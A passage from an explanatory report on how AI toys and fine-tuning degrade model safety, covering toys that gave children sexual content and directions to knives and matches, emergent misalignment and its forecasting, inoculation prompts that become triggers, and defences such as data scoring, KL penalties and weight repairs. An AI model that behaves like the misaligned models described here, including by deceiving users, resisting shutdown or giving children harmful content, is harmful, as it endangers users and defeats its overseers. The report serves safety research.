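OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this weakness in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Kumma encouraged long interactions by repeatedly asking follow-up questions. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it could not answer. This makes Miko 3 a duller companion, but it also gives a conversation little chance to drift. Whoever builds the wrapper decides how much of a conversation the model receives.

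The answer about knives looks like a purely downstream fault. A general assistant should tell an adult where people keep kitchen knives, so almost any model would fail this test in a toy that didn't restrict it. The long sexual conversations look more like an interacting failure. They seem to have required a model whose safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a toy that keeps the conversation going, and moderation that failed to stop the sexual content. Curio, another toymaker, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, and its talking rocket stayed within its limits even in long conversations, so using OpenAI's technology was probably not enough on its own to cause the failure.

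Public information is not enough to confirm this classification. Kumma was almost ideal for a double-difference test because its owner could change the model, but Murray and colleagues did not report holding the same long conversations with both GPT-4o and Mistral's model. FoloToy has not published the instructions or filter it used at the time, and Curio does not disclose which model its rocket runs on. Kumma's model is also uncertain, since later press reports name the smaller GPT-4o mini.

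### Repairs, updates and a missing supplier

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report for breaking OpenAI's policies. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) lists the advice on lighting matches among the findings that preceded the suspension, but the detailed instructions in PIRG's report came from Mistral's model. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, spent about a week on a safety review and put the bear back on sale before the end of November.

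The repair seems to have worked. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that Kumma no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes when PIRG retested it in December. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that in PIRG's tests a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on longer.

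It is less clear what repaired it. FoloToy's undated statement, *Building AI Toys for Families*, credits stricter content rules and new safeguards in the company's cloud software. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* notes that the web page now offered GPT-5.1 and suggests that dropping GPT-4o accounted for most of the improvement. Both explanations may be right. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run the old model with the new safeguards and the new model with the old ones.

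Replacing a model can also break a product that worked. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete the marks, but a wrapper that passed the answer straight to another program would have stopped working, even though nobody had changed the wrapper.

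A more recent experiment by Neumann and colleagues indicates what changing the model can do. A customer could upgrade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o by changing one line of configuration, and the layer that names the audience would start to matter. The experiment compared two models on sale at the same time, so it doesn't measure how much a typical update changes. The tests of Kumma don't measure that either.

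Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. FoloToy has stated that its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. In 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1 (Landymore, *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). FoloToy may have been wrong about its own product, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes. According to Pendley (2026) in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, by November 2026 it had become less clear which model produced the bear's conversation.

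Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, argues that the ability to change a toy remotely, which let FoloToy repair Kumma, could also make a safe toy dangerous after a family has bought it. She wants a new safety evaluation whenever a toymaker switches suppliers, adds conversational abilities or changes its filter. This seems especially right when the model changes, since a filter's miss rate depends on which answers the model produces.

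A service can also disappear. Harding recalls that owners of Moxie, an $800 robot, could no longer talk to it when its maker, Embodied, went out of business. Children lost a companion that some had grown attached to, though no unsafe answer caused the loss.

### A rabbit with no confirmed supplier

In December 2025, PIRG reported similar conversations with a second toy, the Smart AI Bunny, which the Chinese company Alilo sells for children aged three and up. Alilo advertised the toy as running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers reached sexual subjects after about 20 minutes, compared with 10 for Kumma. One of these conversations had begun with *Peppa Pig*.

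OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, and was investigating. Alilo might have bought access through a reseller, or its advertising might have been wrong. Either way, nobody outside Alilo can say which model failed. The fault therefore can't be classified as inherited, downstream or interacting, because all three categories require a known model to compare with others.

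A supplier can easily lose track of its customers this way. When PIRG signed up as a developer with five AI companies, only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether it was meant for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. PIRG built an imitation AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys that were said to run on Gemini.

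OpenAI says it also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help keep its services from harming minors. But a classifier that reads the text passing through an API can't directly detect that a four-year-old is listening, because an explanation written for an adult contains the same words whoever hears it. The toymaker knows who the audience is, and the classifier can apply a stricter standard only if the toymaker passes that information on.

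Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review. When PIRG retested Alilo's bunny in 2026, it still gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find bleach, batteries and knives. Its filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, as did those of a $120 panda from GoLabs. FoloToy and Alilo both had a year to respond to published failures, and only FoloToy's toy passed the retest, so toymakers appear able to fix the problem.

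In late November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon has since begun removing many of them and is introducing stricter checks for new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). Pendley notes that taking toys off sale does nothing about those that families already own, and she wants the marketplaces to use their purchase records to warn those families directly.

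## Can these failures be predicted before release?

It is better to know that a toy will misbehave before anyone buys it than to take it off sale afterwards. Whether developers can know this depends on what counts as a prediction. Suppose the developer of the doctors' app is about to fine-tune a model on the hospitals' notes. A cautious prediction would be that the model's safety will change somehow. A bolder one would be that the model will comply with harmful requests about 20 percentage points more often. The boldest would name a behaviour that nobody has seen yet, such as the app telling patients to throw away their medicine.

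There is good evidence that forecasts of direction work in some settings but forecasts of size are poor. Nobody has shown that they can name a new kind of failure in advance. For instance, specialists found the results of the insecure-code experiment highly surprising.

Developers can predict without any special tool that fine-tuning will change something, but that prediction doesn't help them choose between two datasets. Neither does a quick look at the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree.

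Researchers have proposed several better prediction methods, all for fine-tuning. A developer who only builds a wrapper can test the finished system without paying for any training, and so has less need for a forecast.

### Scoring each training example

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* calculates its risk score for each training example in four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on 3,000 harmful examples, and train another copy to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a danger direction and a safety direction.
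2. Calculate how a single training step on one example would change the weights.
3. In each block of weights, measure how closely this change follows the danger direction, and subtract how closely it follows the safety direction.
4. Add up the results for all the blocks.

As a formula,

risk score = sum over blocks of (u · d − u · s)

where u is the change from the example, d is the danger direction and s is the safety direction, each scaled to a length of 1. The scaling matters because short answers tend to produce large gradients. Without it, short answers got the highest scores whether or not they did much harm.

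The researchers tested the scores by ranking the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by score and taking five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. The table shows the harmful-compliance rates for Dolly, using one of the two danger directions they tried.

| Model | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
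|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. With He and colleagues' gradient ranking, this happened in only one of six cases, and on Qwen3 8B the examples ranked as most dangerous did the least harm.

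These rankings are good, but they are not quite forecasts, because the scores work only if the calculation starts from a version of the model whose safety is sensitive to small changes. To find one, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. A developer who had already done that could simply test the fine-tuned model, though the scores would still help to show which examples made it less safe.

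The researchers also made some choices after seeing the outcomes. They normally started from the most sensitive version, but in at least three of the 12 combinations they switched to a lower-ranked one because the first version's scores did not consistently predict the damage. The published success rate is therefore probably somewhat too high.

Scores become less useful when a developer applies them to another model family. Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful-compliance rate of 5% after fine-tuning on the Dolly examples it had scored lowest, but 28% after fine-tuning on the examples Qwen3 8B had scored lowest. With Qwen3 8B's scores, the rate still rose from the lowest-scoring of the five groups to the highest. Those scores worked better for larger Qwen3 models, where the lowest-scoring groups led to rates of 7% and 2%.

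A developer also can't tell from a ranking how much damage to expect. When Qwen3 8B was trained on Dolly, its weights at first moved quickly in the danger direction, but its score on a safety measure fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score fell below 1. Harm is therefore not proportional to the distance moved. Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law does predict how the damage grows, but in their account the harmful movement speeds up during training. The two studies define the harmful direction differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Neither gives a developer a usable estimate of the harmful-compliance rate.

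### Reading the original model's internal states

Activations are the numbers that make up a model's internal state. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which questions a model would answer harmfully afterwards.

The researchers gave each test question to the original model, recorded its last-layer activations, and reduced them to 150 numbers by measuring them along 150 random directions. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had other models grade its answers to the same questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). They fitted a linear formula to predict each question's grade from its 150 numbers and checked it by cross-validation, fitting it on some of the questions and testing it on the rest.

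The formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in grades. In one typical case, its prediction error was about 20 points, compared with 26 from always guessing the average grade. Shuffling the grades 200 times never produced a similar result, so the signal is real.

But the researchers fitted the formula to grades they already had from the same fine-tuned model. Developers can use it to help choose further test questions once a model has gone wrong, but not to predict whether a new dataset will make a model go wrong, because the formula doesn't include the training data. The researchers also used only 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 in this part of the study.

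Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used the training data to predict how a model would behave after fine-tuning. They ran each training example through the original model, recorded the internal state at the end of the example, and averaged the results. They then added a multiple of this average to the original model's internal state while asking it test questions. This is meant to make the model behave roughly as it would after training on the data, without changing its weights. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

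They tried it on subliminal learning datasets, in which neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so training evidently had an effect that the average internal state did not capture.

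These figures also make the method look better than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tried adding different multiples of the average and reported the best result as the forecast. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose the multiple this way.

The safety results raise another doubt. For one harmless instruction dataset, adding twice the average raised the rate of unsafe answers from 41% to 47%, and subtracting twice the average raised it to 48%. If the average represented the effect of the data, subtracting it should have had a different effect from adding it. The experiment may instead have measured the effect of disturbing the model in any direction. A second dataset behaved more as expected: adding raised the rate to 52%, and subtracting barely changed it.

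### Directions that stand for character traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait. *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the method for finding one. For sycophancy, a developer has the model answer questions once as a flatterer and once as someone who doesn't flatter. The vector is the difference between the average internal states in the two sets of answers. Nadaf obtained his reckless-speaker directions in a similar way.

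The developer can then compare the training answers with the answers that the original model would give to the same requests:

trait shift = average of (state on training answer − state on model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector. A large positive value for sycophancy is a warning that training on these answers could make the model more sycophantic. The calculation requires access to the model's internal state but no fine-tuning. Its result is a distance, however, and converting that into a rate of bad answers requires results from earlier fine-tuning runs.

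The forecast assumes that a direction keeps its meaning as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, where directions extracted early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model.

A direction may not measure the trait it is named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used directions for seven traits, including evil, apathetic and humorous, but cautions that these directions are not independent psychological assessments. Its sycophancy direction was barely better than chance at distinguishing advice that centred on disagreeing with the user from advice that contained no disagreement.

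A developer who uses an English persona vector to screen data in a less common language may also miss problems. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the English direction for the assistant's character had a similarity of 0.92 to the directions for languages with plenty of training text, but only 0.71 to the directions for languages with little.

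### Forecasting named failures from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is the best test of forecasting so far. Chen, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and tested for 16 failures they had named in advance, such as deception, sycophancy and resistance to being shut down. They used 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, each with one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned answer significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless data usually caused in the same model.

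The forecaster has four inputs. To produce the first, an AI agent samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything corrupting in them, and a second model reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards a given failure. The second input is the highest of these scores across all the failures, which measures how corrupting the dataset is in general. The other two are how often the failure emerged in past fine-tuning runs and how often the original model already chose the misaligned answer. A simple statistical formula turns the four numbers into a probability.

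Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets that were also new. They already had the outcomes of these tests but did not use them to fit the formula, which makes this much closer to a real forecast than the other studies. For a pair of cases in which the failure emerged in only one, the formula gives that one the higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, its yes-or-no answers were right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which simply read 100 of the examples and made a prediction, were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time.

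This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the direction of some changes without training the model. The developer would learn little about their size, because the forecaster gives only the probability of an increase. Some increases that counted as failures were smaller than one percentage point.

The result is also weaker evidence than it first appears that the forecaster can identify the specific failure, because removing the score for that failure from the formula made the forecasts no worse. The forecasts mostly combine an estimate of whether the dataset is corrupting with how common each failure is. The forecaster can only predict the 16 failures on its list, and Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting unknown failures as future work.

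The forecaster's most serious limitation concerns interacting failures. Chen and colleagues attributed 8% of the variation in outcomes to the type of failure, 33% to the dataset and 19% to the model. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, although this share also includes random error. Only one of the forecaster's four inputs depends on the model, and that input is weak. The forecaster would presumably have produced similar warnings about insecure code for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although GPT-4o-mini was almost unaffected by it.

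### Who has the data and who has the weights?

When an upstream developer releases a foundation model, it doesn't know what data its customers will use, so it cannot apply these methods to their data. A downstream developer has the data but cannot see the weights or internal state of a model it accesses through an API.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Can an API customer use it? | Did the researchers know the outcome? |
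|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each example | Weights, gradients and a trial fine-tuning run | No | They changed some settings after seeing results |
| Predicting grades from activations | Internal states and grades from the fine-tuned model; it does not use the training data | No | Yes, they fitted the formula to known grades |
| Adding the data's average state | Internal states | No | Yes, they chose the best of several results |
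| Persona vectors | Internal states | No | Depends on the study |
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | The original model's answers and results from other models | Yes | Yes, but they hid it from the forecaster |

A downstream developer who uses public weights has the model and data needed to predict these failures before release. So does a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because its customers upload their data to the computers that hold the model. OpenAI already filters uploaded data, but some of the data that caused misalignment in Chen and colleagues' experiments passed its filter.

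An API customer could also ask how weaker models performed after training on the same data. Three leading AI models made considerably better forecasts when Chen and colleagues gave them this information, though they were still less accurate than the specialised forecaster. Those trial runs cost money, and there may be no results yet for a new dataset.

### Why most warnings could be false

Even an accurate forecasting tool can produce mostly false alarms if harmful fine-tuning jobs are rare. Suppose a fine-tuning service receives 1,000 jobs, 5% of which would produce a harmful model, and its tool catches 80% of the harmful jobs but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The tool would flag 135 jobs, and 95 of them would be safe.

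| Invented figures | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe jobs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, about 30%, are correct, because safe jobs are so much more common than harmful ones that 10% of the safe jobs outnumber 80% of the harmful ones.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens after a warning. If the service responds with an extra day of testing, it does that extra testing on 135 jobs instead of 1,000 and finds 40 of the 50 harmful ones, which seems worthwhile. If it rejects the job, about 70% of the jobs it rejects would have been harmless. The 10 harmful jobs that got no warning are a reason to keep some testing for every job.

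A much larger share of warnings would be correct in a typical experiment, because researchers deliberately include many harmful datasets. In Chen and colleagues' test, the failure emerged in 22% of cases. At that rate, 69% of the hypothetical tool's warnings would be correct.

The hypothetical tool is also more accurate than Chen and colleagues' forecaster. If that forecaster were right about 70% of the time on both harmful and safe cases, and 5% of cases were harmful, only about 11% of its warnings would be correct. Checking for many failures adds more false warnings. If a tool checked for 16 failures and wrongly warned about each 10% of the time, with independent errors, it would give at least one false warning for 81% of safe jobs.

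### Removing the examples that look dangerous

If a developer gets a warning, removing the riskiest examples and training on the rest may not be enough. Guo and colleagues' models complied with more than half of harmful requests even after training on the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict.

Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to guide an AI model that removed suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations in UltraChat, a public training dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, with a tie in one. The results were mixed when they compared this filtering with deleting the same number of examples at random.

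They also had an automated auditor hold open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. Its misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deleting half the data at random led to a rise of 0.21, so using less data evidently did not prevent misalignment by itself.

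## Which precautions during fine-tuning work?

Besides deleting suspicious examples, a developer can add examples, penalise changes to the model, change the goal of training, edit the training prompts, or repair the finished model. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can do all of these, and so can a downstream developer working from public weights. Customers who fine-tune through an API have fewer options.

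| Precaution | What it requires | Can an API customer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or adding examples | The training data; some methods also need gradients or internal states | Yes, in its simpler forms |
| Penalising departure from the original model | Control of the training procedure | Only if the service offers it |
| Changing the training objective | Control of the training procedure and often pairs of good and bad answers | Only if the service offers it |
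| Inoculation prompting | The ability to edit the training prompts | Yes |
| Repairing the model afterwards | For most methods, the finished model's weights | Only by further fine-tuning |

### Choosing the examples

Moderation tools that look for toxic text miss the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for examples that make a model more compliant. It finds a compliance direction by comparing harmful answers with refusals, as with a persona vector, then removes the training examples that push furthest in that direction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that this preserved refusals in two Llama models and one Qwen model. The riskiest examples tended to be long answers to open-ended questions, so removing them could be a problem for a product that has to explain things at length.

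*SAFE-DRIFT* lets a developer limit side effects directly. The developer supplies reference questions that the model should keep answering as before, and sets a limit on how much those answers may change. When that limit matters, the best small change to the weights is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the new task, F measures how sensitive the reference answers are to each direction of change, I is the identity matrix, and α is a positive number that depends on the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two directions improve the new task equally, F is 25 in one and 1 in the other, and α is 1. The best change is then proportional to 1/26 in the sensitive direction and 1/2 in the other, which is 13 times as far. The method picks training examples whose combined effect comes close to this change.

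In one test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 questions from a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions. The reference questions included some from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| How the examples were chosen | Medical accuracy (MedQA) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +3.3 points | −6.9 points |
| By similar wording (DSIR) | +3.9 | −8.3 |
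| By similar gradients (LESS) | +2.1 | −6.2 |
| For variety (Prismatic) | +2.7 | −8.0 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 |

Compared with random selection, SAFE-DRIFT avoided nearly half of the loss in truthfulness but gave up slightly more than half of the gain in medical accuracy. The trade-off was severe because 77% of the candidate examples helped the medical task partly through changes that also affected the reference answers. In an instruction-following test, where that share was 26%, SAFE-DRIFT achieved the best task scores with no loss on the reference test. The method protects only what the reference questions cover, and the developer has to choose those questions.

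A developer can also add protective examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed ordinary instructions and answers into four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Randomly chosen additions helped only moderately and made the models less coherent. They got better results by choosing answers that an aligned model predicts well and deliberately misaligned models predict badly, using the score

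(loss under the misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) ÷ loss under the aligned model

This method did best overall of those they compared, but it was also their own proposal. The misaligned models don't have to be trained on the customer's data, so a fine-tuning service could calculate the scores once and reuse the examples for many customers.

### Penalties and training objectives

A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original by adding a term to the loss:

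loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence from the original model

A larger λ allows less change, but the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty prevented emergent misalignment but made it hard for a model to learn an artificial arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Three were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the KL penalty and inoculation prompting. Another, conditional training, puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each example. The other two, DPO and ORPO, use pairs of better and worse answers. DPO trains the model only to prefer the better answer, while ORPO also trains it to imitate that answer. The paper then tested the models on harmful requests disguised in five ways, such as role-play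 or translation into Zulu, and for narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits.

| Objective | Disguised requests that succeeded after maths training | Dark traits after the longest training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5% | Rose |
| DPO | 9.1% | Rose |
| Conditional | 9.5% | Rose less |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | Rose |
| ORPO | 6.8% | No significant change |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | No significant change |

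The percentages are averages over short and long training runs. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little in short runs but a great deal in long ones, where ORPO and the KL penalty hold up best. The averages support this conclusion for ORPO but not for the KL penalty, which had the highest rate in the maths column. On the other three datasets (engineering, law and cybersecurity), every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the KL penalty is stronger on character traits than on refusals.

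After the longest maths training, ORPO was slightly safer than inoculation prompting but much less accurate at maths. Disguised requests succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5%. ORPO also had unsafe answers to learn from as its "worse" examples, but this extra information can't fully explain its lower rate, because DPO had it too.

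### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removes it when the model is deployed. For instance, a developer training a model on the insecure code could put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The instruction already accounts for the insecure code, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious when the instruction is absent.

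Whether an inoculation prompt works depends on its wording. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a general request for malice and a specific mention of insecure code both worked, but an irrelevant marker did not. Developers therefore have to know what bad behaviour the data might teach, which they don't when a failure is unexpected.

Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation prompting worked well on a model with 32 billion weights but less well on one with 7 billion. In reinforcement learning, telling the model to be evil could stop it from learning the task at all. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in the reinforcement learning of its production models.

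If every training example contains the inoculation prompt, the model may also fail to show the wanted behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, propose leaving the prompt out of some examples. In one of their six experiments, the training answers were in French, the wanted trait, and mostly in capital letters, the unwanted one. They found the 5% of examples without the unwanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six experiments, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Mistaking an example with the unwanted trait for a clean one did much more harm than the reverse, so it is safer to keep the inoculation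 prompt on doubtful examples.

An upstream developer can try to build similar protection into a model before anyone fine-tunes it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where the model was then fine-tuned on risky advice, this cut misaligned answers from 49% to 21% in the domain of that advice and from 41% to 17% in other domains. Inoculation prompting during fine-tuning still did better in the domain of the advice.

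### Misalignment that returns in the right context

Dubiński and colleagues asked models that looked safe after one of these precautions questions that resembled their training data. For models trained on insecure code, they asked for the answer as a Python string. For models trained on insecure code that a teacher had requested, they told the model that the answer was for a class.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | To questions resembling the training data |
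|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Diluting bad data hid much of the misalignment. An earlier study found that emergent misalignment requires at least 75% insecure code, but this seems to hold only for ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues still saw some misalignment when only 5% of the code was insecure if they asked for answers as Python strings. Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly.

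Inoculation prompts can become triggers themselves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes a model claim to be Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without that instruction, the inoculated model almost never made the claim, compared with 31% of the time for a model trained without inoculation. With the instruction, the inoculated model made the claim nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, although the rates varied greatly between training runs.

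After GPT-4.1 underwent inoculated training on insecure code, a system prompt as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led it to give misaligned answers. The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. If one company inoculates a model and another writes the system prompt, the second could trigger the behaviour without knowing that the first had trained the model on it.

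### Repairing a finished model

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. SafeTune is the software behind the earlier finding that 15 of 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and measured refusals on seven benchmarks. Training on mathematics lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, while training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code barely changed the Qwen model's refusal rate but lowered the smaller Llama model's by 64.5 points.

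They then compared precautions on some of these models. The quickest repair, called task arithmetic, needs no training on the customer's data:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (weights of a copy with extra safety training − original weights)

SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning while removing the parts of the gradients that conflict with safety. Unlearning trains the already fine-tuned model to avoid harmful answers. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests.

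| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

All three precautions helped, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. Each result also comes from a single run. Seven other published methods did barely better than no precaution.

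The strength of a safety repair has to suit the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, which lowered its refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMerge, a repair that adjusts the model layer by layer, raised the refusal rate to 72.0% in 4.3 seconds and slightly raised the model's score on medical exam questions. Another repair, task arithmetic at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score from about 51% to 21%.

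A repair can also succeed on general tests and fail in the product's own domain. Seth and colleagues trained a model to assess loans, then repaired it and adjusted its internal states while it ran. The repaired model refused 97.5% of harmful requests in general tests, compared with 91.5% for the original. But in tests of fair lending, 83% of its answers used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify decisions, up from 67% for the original.

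Companies that download a fine-tuned model may not know how it was trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) offers a removable patch that is made from the original model and can be used on many models fine-tuned from it. On eight Llama models, the patch recovered a little over half of the average loss across safety, cybersecurity, unnecessary refusals and general ability. On Qwen models, the gains in safety came with sharper losses in helpfulness or ability.

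### When a precaution makes a model less safe

Vaccine is a defence that disturbs a model's internal states during training to make its refusals more robust. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), it can instead weaken refusals when the training data are harmless. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning. The original model did so 4.5% of the time.

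| Precaution | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

According to the researchers, Vaccine chooses its disturbances from the gradient of the training loss, and when the data contains no harmful examples, these disturbances push the model towards harmful behaviour. Vaccine's designers intended it for the upstream developer's safety training, so using it during a customer's fine-tuning may be part of the problem.

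The researchers' method combines a KL penalty, applied while the model is deliberately disturbed, with a penalty on changes to the most vulnerable layers. It also raised the score on a coding test from 72% to 78%. These results are strong, but the researchers were testing their own method, and other groups have yet to reproduce them.

Vaccine does better in some other settings. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) compares defences when the fine-tuning data include harmful examples. Each cell gives the harmfulness score (lower is better), then accuracy on the new task.

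| Precaution | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5, 41.2% | 26.1, 56.8% | 11.3, 60.0% |
| Vaccine | 5.4, 23.2% | 21.0, 52.7% | 12.1, 63.3% |
| RepNoise | 29.9, 37.0% | 23.8, 57.2% | 20.0, 64.4% |
| Lisa | 5.3, 38.9% | 7.6, 54.4% | 2.7, 52.6% |
| SafeInstruct | 6.6, 42.5% | 9.1, 58.7% | 6.9, 60.1% |

Vaccine made Llama much safer but nearly halved its accuracy, and it did not make Qwen any safer. A precaution, like an adaptation, can thus interact with the foundation model.

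### Which precautions have held up?

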